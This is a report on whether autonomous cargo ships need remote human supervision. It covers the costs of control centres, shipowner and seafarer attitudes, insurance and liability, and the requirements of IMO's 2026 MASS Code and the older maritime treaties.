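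The economic case for full autonomy improves with the number of ships, because a control centre needs more staff as the fleet grows, while an extra copy of the software costs almost nothing. At MUNIN's discount rate, saving 125,000 dollars a year on a ship for 25 years is worth about 1.3 million dollars when the ship is delivered. If safety did not suffer, these savings could justify spending about 120 million dollars on full autonomy for 90 ships, or 1.3 billion dollars for 1,000 ships.

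Shipowners often order ships in small numbers for particular trades, which makes this harder. Nordahl, in *Cost and Benefits of Autonomous Ships in Short Sea Transport*, suggests combining standard ship systems with designs adapted to each use, so that manufacturers can produce them in quantity. This would also reduce the cost of approval, because experience with one ship would count towards approving others like it.

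Finally, some ships may not be worth protecting so carefully. Rødseth suggests that the total loss of an uncrewed ship "may be acceptable" if it carries nothing harmful, because no crew would die and the harm to the environment would be limited. The owner of the 5 million dollar ship in the break-even table could accept one extra loss every 40 years of operation. This applies only if the ship sinks without hitting anyone else.

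### What better AI changes

Much of the argument predates AI models that can interpret an unfamiliar scene. In 2018, engineers would have had to anticipate a burning dock or a hand-painted warning sign, collect examples and program a response. Christensen and colleagues used general-purpose models with no ship-specific training. Handling another kind of rare situation may now take little extra work, since the same model can attempt many of them.

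The models described some hazards much better than others. Christensen and colleagues found that the worst-scoring quarter of all the models' descriptions included 64 per cent of those for diver's flags and 30 per cent of those for people in the water, but only 1 per cent of those for fires. Some answers sensibly recommended slowing down or keeping clear even though the model had not recognised the hazard. Current models would probably recognise more of these hazards.

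Christensen and colleagues expect that adding radar and other sensors would help the models choose safer paths. They also suggest smaller models that could run on board, because they tested models over the internet, which a ship without a connection could not reach. Each time an operator takes over, the centre gains a labelled example of a hard case, so a supervised fleet could produce the training data that later ships need to operate on their own.

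Ordinary traffic also causes difficulties. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of sensing and collision avoidance, lists interpreting the international collision rules and translating them into algorithms as a continuing challenge. Some of the rules rely on "good seamanship", which is hard to program.

A model that handled every test scene correctly would still be hard to prove safe, because it can respond to almost anything, which gives testers an almost unlimited range of situations to check. AI may help by generating more varied simulations, but someone still has to decide whether they resemble the sea closely enough. Better software may also notice a fault earlier, but it cannot repair a seized bearing or attach a towline. A person or company will still have to be accountable for what the ship does.

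Better AI also makes the centre cheaper, which reduces the gain from closing it. If each operator could supervise 24 ships, and the rest of the round-the-clock staff shrank in proportion, a centre would cost about 46,000 dollars per ship per year under MUNIN's assumptions. An extra 0.14 percentage points of risk would then cancel the saving from closing it. As AI improves, owners may therefore reach a very small centre first and have less and less reason to remove the last few people.

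### When the argument would fail

The economic argument for keeping operators depends on the centre costing little per ship and preventing expensive accidents. The argument is weak if each operator can supervise only one or two ships, or if the company has too few ships to share a centre. A small owner could pay another company for supervision, as the owners of the ships monitored from Horten do, but the price would still depend on how many ships each operator could handle.

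The case for keeping remote operators would also fail if they prevented few accidents. They might miss the same hazards as the automation, or emergencies might develop too quickly for them to respond. If handovers caused more accidents than they prevented, the owner would be paying for a control centre that made the ship more dangerous.

Changes outside the ship could help as much as better software. New rules, or an exchange of planned routes between ships, would make other vessels easier to predict. Ships on a route with little traffic could benefit sooner, although a single fishing boat that does not share its route could still be hard to predict.

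Finally, a large fleet of similar ships could gather the evidence while still supervised. The centre would record every request for help and every time an operator corrected the automation. If thousands of ship-years passed with hardly any useful interventions, the owner could estimate the losses the centre was preventing and compare them with the cost of running it. Fleets of inexpensive, nearly identical vessels on quiet routes will probably reach that point first, because they accumulate experience quickly and their accidents would cause the smallest losses.

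## Why are shipowners unwilling to leave ships unsupervised?

Rødseth and Wennersberg think owners are unlikely to leave something as valuable as a ship without supervision. An owner might therefore be unwilling to close a control centre even if the fleet's records showed that it prevented hardly any losses. This is Rødseth and Wennersberg's own judgement. They cite legal and technical literature for some of their other reasons against full autonomy, but no survey of owners or interviews with them for this one.

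### Has anyone asked the owners?

Most shipowners probably have more urgent concerns than uncrewed ships, but the surveys that suggest this cannot show whether owners would leave a ship unsupervised. For the International Chamber of Shipping's *ICS Maritime Barometer Report 2024-2025* (2025), senior executives, nearly 43 per cent of them shipowners, rated twelve risks to their business, from political instability to extreme weather. Uncrewed ships were not on the list. The next edition drew on 185 executives, about half of them owners, according to Cyprus Mail's *Maritime leaders look for clarity as risks stack up* (2026). *Geopolitical Instability Remains Shipping's Top Concern for Fourth Straight Year* (Schuler, 2026) reports that they were most worried about politics, cyberattacks, regional regulations, paperwork and trade barriers.

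Roland Berger's evidence that the industry prefers to keep people in charge is limited. The consultancy questioned just over 20 people at a trade fair, including shipbuilders, suppliers and consultants as well as operators. When asked what "autonomous shipping" means, 41 per cent said remote control, 29 per cent partial remote control and 29 per cent full autonomy. Their definitions may not match the kind of ship they prefer.

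In *Navigating Autonomy*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Delis (2025) ranks what matters to owners at different IMO degrees of autonomy. At degree two, with seafarers still aboard, costs and business advantages come first. At degrees three and four, with nobody aboard, reliable technology and clear legal rules become more important. The ability to respond to emergencies ranks high throughout. However, the thesis relies on "expert insights", which may not be the owners' own. The priorities also change when the crew leaves the ship, so we can learn little from them about removing the shore-based operator as well.

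Companies have made few public statements, but these are more direct. Carsten Haagensen of the survey company Ocean Infinity wrote for MarineLink in September 2026 that control "isn't removed; it is redistributed". Ocean Infinity sells remotely supervised services, so the statement partly describes its own product. BIMCO, a large shipowners' association, cautiously supports autonomous ships in its board's position statement, *Autonomous Ships*, and does not rule out unsupervised ones. BIMCO's standard management contract also covers fully autonomous ships.

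Polaris Shipping is studying whether it can leave the bridge of a very valuable ship, a 325,000-tonne ore carrier, empty on the open ocean. The crew would still be within reach, and the company wants to base the limits partly on how quickly they can respond, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. Many ships have already run their engine rooms unattended at night for decades, with an alarm to wake the engineer on duty. Owners therefore accept unwatched machinery, but there is no comparable evidence that they would accept a ship with nobody on call.

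Cargo owners have even less of a voice in this research, although a full load of containers can be worth more than the ship.

### What an owner can lose

Shipowners share most accident costs with insurers. They buy hull and machinery insurance for damage to the ship, and protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance for most liabilities to other people. P&I clubs are mutual associations in which shipowners insure one another.

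| Loss | Who usually pays |
|---|---|
| Damage to the ship, or its total loss | Hull insurer |
| Damage to another ship in a collision | Hull insurer, P&I club or both, depending on the policy |
| Claims for cargo, pollution and wreck removal | P&I club |
| Income lost while the ship is out of service | The owner, unless it has bought loss-of-hire insurance |
| Customers lost because of a damaged reputation | The owner |

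The clubs also share large claims. Marsh's *The Pooling Agreement* explains that the owner's club pays the first $10 million and all the clubs in the International Group, an association of the main clubs, share the next $90 million. Reinsurance covers the rest up to $3.1 billion, or $1 billion for oil pollution. Other owners therefore help pay when an unsupervised ship has an accident, so they have reason to care how a fellow member runs it.

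A single accident can strain even this system. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. By July 2026 the cost was threatening the limits of the clubs' reinsurance, InsuranceAsia News reported. The accident shows that the price of the ship can be a small part of the total cost, though it isn't evidence that supervision prevents disasters, because the Dali had a full crew and pilots aboard.

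Insurance also weakens the argument that owners will watch a ship because it is expensive. A well-insured owner loses much less than the ship's price if it sinks. The argument is stronger for losses that owners bear themselves and when the insurer might refuse to pay.

### When software makes a ship unseaworthy

Under English law, a hull insurer generally need not pay for a loss caused by unseaworthiness if the owner knew the ship was unseaworthy when sending it to sea. Seaworthiness has always covered both the hull and the competence of the crew. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Are autonomous ships the future of maritime shipping for supply chains*, suggests that owners may now need software experts to check the systems that steer the ship. An owner who knowingly sent a ship to sea with a serious software fault might therefore have no hull cover for the resulting accident.

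If an unsupervised ship ran aground, its owner might also have to pay a cargo claim that the owner of a supervised ship could have refused. Many cargo contracts follow the Hague or Hague-Visby Rules, treaties that require the carrier to take due care to make the ship seaworthy before it sails. A carrier that has done so is not liable for damage caused by navigation errors by the master, the crew or its other employees. A remote operator on the carrier's payroll may well count as such an employee, but software does not fit the wording.

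Courts may not accept that human error carries such an odd advantage, and the owner might have other defences, such as a defect that careful checks could not have found. BIMCO acknowledges that autonomous ships could affect these cargo rules.

### Cyberattacks

Hull insurers commonly exclude damage from the malicious use of a computer, while P&I clubs generally cover the harm such attacks do to others. Suppose attackers send a ship false position signals and it hits a reef. The club would normally pay to clean up the oil, but the hull insurer might pay nothing for the ship unless the owner had bought extra cover. If a programming mistake had caused the same grounding, the hull insurer would usually pay. The owner would need to prove whether an attack or a mistake was the cause, perhaps using records from a ship that has sunk.

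P&I clubs exclude war and terrorism, so an attack by a state could leave the owner without the club's cover too. The International Chamber of Shipping says state-sponsored or state-linked cyberattacks are increasing. Insurers also lack a good standard for judging an owner's precautions. According to the University of Southampton's *Navigating Cyber Risks on Autonomous Ships*, current guidelines have no enforceable measures and do not address the specific needs of autonomous ships.

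Conventional ships also depend on computers, but their crews can look out of the window and steer by hand. An operator ashore can provide some of the same protection by noticing when the camera picture does not match the reported position. However, the operator's link to the ship gives attackers another way into its systems.

### How insurers cover uncrewed ships today

Owners of early uncrewed vessels relied on specialist policies, such as the one that the P&I insurer Shipowners' Club introduced in 2018 and describes in *Technology, risk and insurance*. In July 2026 the International Group announced that its clubs could share claims from autonomous ships as they do claims from conventional ones. Hill Dickinson's *International Group confirms pooling arrangements for autonomous vessels* (2026) explains that this includes fully unmanned ships at every level of autonomy. If a system error or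 a mistake in the control centre causes a collision, the club treats the liability as usual.

Liability insurers have not refused in principle to cover unsupervised ships, but each insurer still decides which ships to accept. In *De risking MASS*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood expects underwriters to examine a ship's operating limits, fallback states, test results and data logs. It also expects them to ask where the control centre is, how the owner trains its staff, whether it operates around the clock and how it escalates problems. An owner with no centre would have to persuade the insurer that the questions about the centre did not matter.

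Gard, one of the clubs, told Stephenson Harwood that it could offer remotely operated ships "the exact same scope and limit of cover" as crewed ships. No club appears to have published what it would charge for an unsupervised ship, which could qualify for shared cover in theory and still be too expensive to insure. IUMI's *Autonomous / unmanned transports* (2026), a policy paper from the international union of marine insurers, lists industry standards, certification and verified safe performance as conditions for insurability.

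Even before the July announcement, insurance did not seem to be the main obstacle. Delis ranks it fairly low at every degree of autonomy. In Roland Berger's small survey, 14 per cent of respondents named the availability of insurance as a barrier, while 26 per cent named regulatory uncertainty and 28 per cent connected infrastructure.

### What else a supervisor does for the owner

A supervisor is useful to an owner even on voyages with no danger of collision, because orders can change at short notice. In October 2026, InsuranceAsia News reported that the container ship GFS Pride had sunk in the Strait of Hormuz after a projectile hit it. An owner with another ship a few hours behind would want to turn that ship round at once, even at night.

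Someone also has to decide what to do about a fault while it is still minor. In *The MASS Code*, a 2026 opinion piece, Ramidi argues that owners of ships with no engineers aboard should set rules for when a defect means slowing down, changing course for a port or sending a repair crew. A person still has to apply those rules when the sensor readings are unclear.

After an accident, people ashore have to agree terms with a salvage company, tell the coastguard what the ship is carrying and answer questions from the port. Just before the Dali hit the bridge, a pilot's warning gave police time to stop traffic from entering it. Software could send such a warning too, but only if its designers had anticipated the situation and arranged for someone to receive the warning.

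Supervision also leaves a record of who decided what. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Act now, not later* describes a hypothetical collision between an autonomous ship and a fishing boat, with no master to interview and no log written by a person. Ramidi proposes settling in advance who may change the voyage plan, override the automation, declare a communications emergency or let the ship continue with damaged equipment. An unsupervised ship would probably record more data than a conventional bridge, but investigators might still struggle to work out why the software chose a particular course.

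A duty manager on call could provide most of these services, so they are a weaker reason to pay for a centre staffed by qualified navigators.

### The liability a centre creates

A control centre also adds liabilities. The International Group does not treat the centre's staff as seafarers, and P&I insurance does not cover a fire in the centre or an operator's injury at work, so the owner needs ordinary employers' liability, property and business interruption insurance. One breakdown or break-in could affect every ship the centre supervises.

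A control centre may also make it harder for an owner to plead ignorance. In the United States, a shipowner can ask a court to limit its liability to the ship's value after the accident plus its pending freight, but generally only if the cause was outside the owner's "privity or knowledge". If a company's centre had received alarms about a failing generator for six hours before the ship hit a bridge, the centre's log, which can protect a careful owner, would give the victims' lawyers good evidence of what the company knew.

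If another company runs the centre, it and the shipowner also have to divide liability. BIMCO's contract for managing autonomous ships, AUTOSHIPMAN, gives them a standard way to do this, but it does not bind third parties, such as the owner of a fishing boat that their ship sinks. Hill Dickinson notes that it is still unsettled who is liable when both a person and an automated system contribute to an accident. An unsupervised ship would avoid some disputes about the operator, but its owner could still end up in court with the software company.

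### What Norwegian captains and mates think

Researchers know much more about seafarers' views than about owners'. In a 2023 survey of nearly 7,000 people working on Norwegian ships, 1,009 captains and mates answered an open question about the safety of autonomous ships. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of NTNU published an analysis of the answers in 2026. They used a structural topic model, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together, and then read the answers to interpret the groups. They identified 12 challenges, listed by Norwegian SciTech News, which fall roughly into four areas.

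| Area | What the officers were concerned about |
|---|---|
| Human control | Reliable automation under human control; the ability to override it; continued human presence |
| Technology | Reliability; backup systems; performance in different conditions, such as high waves |
| People | Loss of skill and awareness; enough crew; usable systems and training |
| Organisation | Who does important tasks such as maintenance; how to handle emergencies; a gradual, controlled introduction |

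The officers do trust some automation. Aalberg reports in *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* that 2,016 bridge officers rated their trust in the automation they already use at an average of 4.08 out of 5. Seafarers as a whole averaged only 2.19 when asked whether they agreed that autonomous vessels and more automation would make shipping safer. The gap between the scores is inexact because they come from different groups and questions, but 2.19 is clearly on the side of disagreement.

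Many officers worried as much about themselves as about the machines. They expected to become less alert and to lose the skills they would need when something failed, which surprised Aalberg. Others doubted that software would behave like a good sailor. For instance, some ferry captains give way to large cruise ships even when the collision rules give the ferry priority, because everyone in those waters expects it. A ship that followed the written rules might cause the danger that this custom prevents.

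Officers who take more pride in their profession also seem to trust autonomy less. Each additional point of professional commitment on the five-point scale was associated with 21 per cent less trust, after Aalberg controlled for age, experience, ship type and other differences. This does not show that pride causes distrust, or that the proudest officers are wrong. Aalberg did not ask about job security, so we cannot tell from the survey whether fear of losing work plays a part.

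These views come from seafarers, who have to live with the automation at sea, whereas owners compare its risks with its savings. About half of the bridge officers in the survey answered the open question, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. The results matter to owners mainly because they hope to recruit such officers for their control centres. Officers and owners may also share a concern about emergencies, which ranks high in Delis's thesis too.

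### Would a good safety record change owners' minds?

Experience can build trust. Aalberg spent nine days on highly automated Norwegian ferries and found that crews gradually came to trust automatic crossing and docking as they saw it perform well. Some came to rely on it too much. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Navigating Towards Autonomy* (2024) reports that, within about six months, most people at a maritime workshop moved from "not at all confident" to "somewhat confident" in how the industry assures the safety of autonomous systems. People who attend such workshops are probably more interested in the technology than the average shipowner is.

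Owners' willingness to leave ships unsupervised would depend much on who could see autonomous ships' records. Liam Talbot, in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, wants the industry to show that confidence in autonomous ships can be established "repeatedly and transparently", and warns against every company and regulator developing its own approach. If companies keep their failures private, or count them differently, one fleet's insurer will have little reason to rely on another fleet's good record.

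Once unsupervised ships have a credible safety record, owners should become less reluctant to risk losses that insurance covers. Insurers could estimate how often these ships have accidents and set premiums accordingly, and owners could compare the premium with the cost of a remote control centre, as in the earlier break-even calculation. The worst accidents would cost no less, but insurers already cover conventional ships that could bring down a bridge.

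A good safety record is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because ten years without an incident might mean only that nobody had tried, and because attackers choose when to strike and learn from earlier attempts.

A record also can't settle who is liable when software makes a mistake. Legislators and courts have to decide that, and Hill Dickinson hopes they will have resolved some of these questions by 2032. Unclear liability is a reason for caution about uncrewed ships in general, but not necessarily for supervising them, because the owner will face claims either way.

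Supervision gives shipowners a way to show reasonable care, which courts often judge partly by what others in the same business do. While every comparable ship has an operator on call, the first owner to do without one would have to explain that choice after any serious accident, even if the ship had a perfect record until then.

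## Do the rules allow a ship that nobody supervises?

Under IMO's new MASS Code, every autonomous cargo ship should have a human master who can intervene, however good the automation is. The Code is not binding, but older, binding treaties also assume that a master and crew run the ship. An owner who could prove that unsupervised ships were safe and cheap would therefore still have a legal problem.

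### What the MASS Code covers

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* on 22 May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. The Code is for cargo ships that come under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. These are mostly ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. IMO asks governments to apply the Code to smaller ships too, as far as practicable. The Code does not cover warships or high-speed cargo craft.

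Few of the ships already in service clearly fall within this scope. Yara Birkeland and the ASKO ships stay in Norwegian waters, the Lavik–Oppedal ferries carry passengers, and Reach Remote 1 is almost certainly too small. National authorities decide what these ships may do, though they can borrow from the Code.

The Code defines a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". A ship whose software makes every decision on an ordinary day can qualify, but it still needs a master. The Code does not include IMO's four old degrees of autonomy, though some press reports give the impression that it permits all of them. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships*, for example, describes a range that ends with "fully autonomous vessels able to make decisions independently".

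### Must someone always be able to intervene?

A human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have "the means to intervene when necessary". The crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over". IMO's stated reason is that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations.

The shipping news site gCaptain calls the ability to intervene "a hard condition, not a general aspiration", which is fair within the Code but too strong as a description of the law. Governments may waive the Code's chapters on particular functions, such as mooring, but the clause about the master is among the principles that apply in all cases. However, the clause uses "should", and no government has to adopt it.

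Full autonomy therefore does not fit the Code, but constrained autonomy mostly does. The Code does not require a person to watch the ship continuously, and either a person or other software may supervise a function. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over, which is much like requiring T_DL to be longer than T_MR, but the Code gives no numbers.

Some of the Code's wording fits constrained autonomy less well. Its examples of events that should trigger an alert include a critical system that "exceeds or is about to exceed" its ODD, but under constrained autonomy, an alert after the ship has left the ODD would be too late. Under the Code, operators should also be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". In the simulated ferry experiment, people often failed to meet that standard even with a minute's notice.

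The master also has to approve the voyage plan and any change to it. The navigation system may leave the planned route within limits set in advance, and should alert the master if conditions call for a departure from the plan. This resembles the earliest version of constrained autonomy. A ship would not comply if it rerouted itself around a storm overnight and the master learned of it in the morning.

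### Where does the master have to be?

The master may be on board or at a remote control centre. A ship with nobody aboard therefore needs a centre, and a duty manager on call at home would not be enough.

Under the Code, the master should be on board whenever crew or other people are, which limits the order in which an owner can move the crew ashore. Massterly's plan to move the master last fits this rule. Kooij and colleagues' third step conflicts with it, because the master goes ashore while two engineers stay. An owner following that plan would have to keep a master on board until the engineers could leave too, and would lose the 216,000 euros a year that the step was supposed to save.

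The MUNIN crews who board for the approach to port would also need to include a master. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time and each has time to become familiar with the ship before taking command.

### May one master be responsible for several ships?

The Code allows each ship only one master at a time but sets no limit on how many ships a master may command. IMO clearly expects centres to operate several ships. Each ship's flag State, the country where it is registered, issues a document specifying the ship's minimum staff. A centre with several ships also needs an overall plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, and every flag State involved has to approve that plan. Screens showing alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let an operator pass some ships to a colleague.

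Other provisions make it hard for one master to command many ships. The master should receive alerts at all times. In an emergency, the master and other dedicated operators should be able to take control until the emergency is over, and one master could hardly do this for six ships in the same gale.

A joint working group of IMO committees raised the possibility of an unsupervised ship in April 2023, and the UK and co-sponsors returned to it in a 2025 paper, which is in the records of the Council of the EU. The Code that IMO adopted still doesn't settle whether such a ship is allowed.

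Uncrewed ships might not save money if the rules require a separate master for each ship. MUNIN's plan has one captain on duty for every thirty ships, which costs about 12,000 dollars per ship per year at the plan's average pay. If every ship needed its own master on duty, the cost per ship would rise by nearly 340,000 dollars a year, about three quarters of the owner's estimated net saving. Massterly's plan to have one supervisor act as master for a group of operators also depends on whether the rules allow one master for several ships.

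The Code therefore adds a minimum requirement to the earlier economic comparison. An owner who follows it can use better automation to spread the staff over more ships, but cannot close the centre, even if the expected losses from closing it are tiny.

### What centres and their links need

A remote control centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Inspectors check the centre and its connection to the ship before issuing a certificate, then every year, and again after major changes to equipment or software. The ship's own certificate comes with a list of approved centres, so an owner who wants a backup centre has to get it approved in advance.

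Operators should at least meet the standard for the job set by STCW, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, and have extra training in remote operation. Governments may count time in a control centre as sea service when operators renew their certificates. This would help owners keep experienced staff ashore, but an operator could then renew a certificate without having been to sea for years.

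The Code largely leaves the choice of risk assessment method to the owner and the authority. Neurohr and colleagues' 2025 proposal for certifying centres would help by creating a shared database of hazards, sorted by source, so that assessors would start from the same list instead of each compiling their own.

The link between ship and centre should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity falls, the most important data should be sent first. If the link fails completely, the ship should enter a fallback state "when necessary". It may therefore continue through a short interruption in mid-ocean, as MUNIN planned, even though the master cannot intervene until the link returns.

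IMO is stricter about security incidents. If an attack cuts communication, the ship should enter a fallback state and stay there until secure contact returns. If the fallback is to stop, this rule could encourage the jamming that Rødseth warned about.

Designers have to define each fallback in advance and be able to test it. A fallback should not create an intolerable risk, and the risk assessment may require more than one independent fallback to be available at any time. The owner also needs a contingency plan, such as sending a tug, in case the ship goes beyond its fallback states.

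### Look-out, crew and rescue

The Code supplements the older treaties, whose requirements stay in force until governments amend them. IMO's review of its treaties identified SOLAS, STCW and the international collision regulations (COLREG) as among those with the highest priority, according to a keynote speech published by JSTRA, a Japanese ship technology association.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires each ship to be in the charge of a master and officers with suitable qualifications. This is the clearest legal barrier to full autonomy, because software has no qualifications in the treaty's sense. A master ashore, however, can plausibly be in charge of a ship.

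COLREG requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. A ship on which neither people nor sensors keep a look-out would plainly break this rule. It is unsettled whether an operator can satisfy it through cameras and microphones, and even less clear whether software can do so alone. Under the Code, operators may keep a watch from a remote control centre and navigation systems should monitor the surroundings continuously, but the ship still has to comply with COLREG.

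Constrained autonomy depends more on whether the look-out must be a person than on any other point in the older rules. If it must, operators cannot do other work while waiting for an alert, and someone responsible for six ships has to keep six look-outs at once. The owner might then need one operator per ship, however good the automation is. The same doubt applies to B ZERO's plan to leave the bridge empty while the crew sleeps.

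**Manning and watchkeeping.** SOLAS requires enough crew for safe operation but leaves the number to the flag State. STCW requires the officer in charge of the navigational watch to be on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as a chartroom. The Code suggests that a government may get round this by treating a remote control centre as such a location. This stretches the wording considerably, because a chartroom is next to the bridge and a centre may be on another continent. According to IMO's report of the May meeting, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of how centres perform to decide the matter. The working group kept the provision.

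A master must help people in distress at sea if they can do so without serious danger to the ship or the people on it. This duty still applies when the ship has no crew. Under the Code, the ship and centre should have a rescue plan, and the rescue equipment should work with nobody aboard to operate it. People the ship picks up need safe accommodation and a way to talk to the centre.

An uncrewed ship may therefore need some shelter, heating and water, which would reduce the savings from removing the deckhouse. Rescued castaways are also "persons on board", so on a literal reading the master should join them, which is impossible in mid-ocean. IMO presumably did not intend this, since the rescue chapter provides for contact with a centre. More fundamentally, if an unsupervised ship's sensors detected a life raft, nobody would have the authority or the duty to decide whether to turn back for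 it.

The treaties therefore leave little room for a ship with no master, but more for one whose master and officers are ashore. Until governments amend the treaties or agree how to read them, it will remain unclear whether software may keep the look-out and whether a distant office can count as part of the bridge.

### More than one country has a say

A centre need not be in the flag State, the country where its ships are registered. Døving's idea of regional centres would probably put one ship's operators in several countries. The flag State could withdraw a foreign centre's certificate, but the host country's police and courts would have authority over the building and staff. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* lists centres outside the flag State among the issues the group had to consider.

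Coastal states may also set conditions. When it adopted the Code, the committee urged governments to facilitate the operation of compliant ships, along with any additional safety measures needed in their own waters. At the May meeting, one country insisted on its right to regulate the entry of such ships. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis of the draft, treats entry to coastal waters as one of two points on which the Code's conformity with UNCLOS is in question. So an owner could satisfy the flag State and still have to negotiate with every country on the route.

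### How authorities approve ships now

There are no binding international rules, so national authorities and classification societies judge each operation individually, as described to them. In a 2020 circular, Norway's maritime authority set out what owners must document for uncrewed or partly uncrewed operation. The US Coast Guard issued a work instruction in June 2026, and in August its *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) drew the industry's attention to the new Code.

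The Code describes a similar process. The owner writes a "concept of operations", which covers what the ship will do, where, under what limits and with which people. The authority and the owner agree how to judge the ship, using the safety of a conventional ship as the standard. The owner then assesses the risks, gets the preliminary design approved and tests the ship. Simulations can help but should not replace full-scale trials.

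During the trials, the authority can issue provisional certificates for a limited period and area. The owner should add safeguards that the finished design will not have, such as a different mode of operation. The crew on Yara Birkeland are a similar safeguard.

This process suits new technology because the authority can examine the actual ship and route. It is also slow, and the approvals are hard to reuse. Another authority can learn little from an approval for one fjord unless the approval specifies the conditions that made the operation safe. Rødseth and colleagues proposed the operational envelope partly for this reason. If the approval specifies traffic, visibility, equipment and staffing, another authority can check whether an operation in its own waters falls within the same limits.

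IMO has adopted the operational envelope, but owners get only part of its benefit because they can reuse much of the analysis behind an approval but not the approval itself. The envelope must include the geographic area, and the certificates lapse if the ship changes flag. Adding a second ship to a control centre may also require reviewing the assumptions behind the first approval.

IACS (2026), the international association of classification societies, believes a lack of clear requirements is the main obstacle to autonomous ships. Its members write such requirements and earn money by checking that ships meet them, so they have a financial interest in this view. A lack of requirements also doesn't explain why Yara Birkeland's collision-avoidance software was still waiting for tests in 2024.

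### When will the rules become binding?

IMO plans to learn from the voluntary Code before introducing a mandatory one. The dates below come from MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, except the start of the trial phase, which comes from JSTRA.

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The committee works out how the trial phase will run |
| 2027 | The trial phase begins |
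| 2028 | Work starts on the mandatory code and a new SOLAS chapter |
| By 1 July 2030 | IMO adopts the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

The trial phase has no framework yet. The committee's working group ran out of time to discuss one in May. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) sets the next meeting for 14 to 18 December 2026, where the group's tasks include designing a reporting template and a shared data store. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry group One Sea wants governments to record what holds the technology back.

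Companies now publish little about how often operators intervene, so shared data would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence. The Code already calls for ships to keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct both remote commands and automated decisions. But every ship that follows the Code will have a master who can intervene. Data from the trial phase can therefore show how often masters intervene and how many ships they can handle, but the trials will provide no direct experience of ships without a master.

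Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested that the mandatory code take effect in 2036 instead of 2032. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit. Some countries lack the experts to oversee such ships. Other delegations argued that the date should not matter more than the quality of the rules.

Unless IMO exempts existing ships, a ship delivered in 2028 and sailed for 25 years would spend 21 of them under the mandatory code, or 17 if the code is delayed until 2036. Its owner has to decide whether to include cabins for a master and crew before anyone has written that code.
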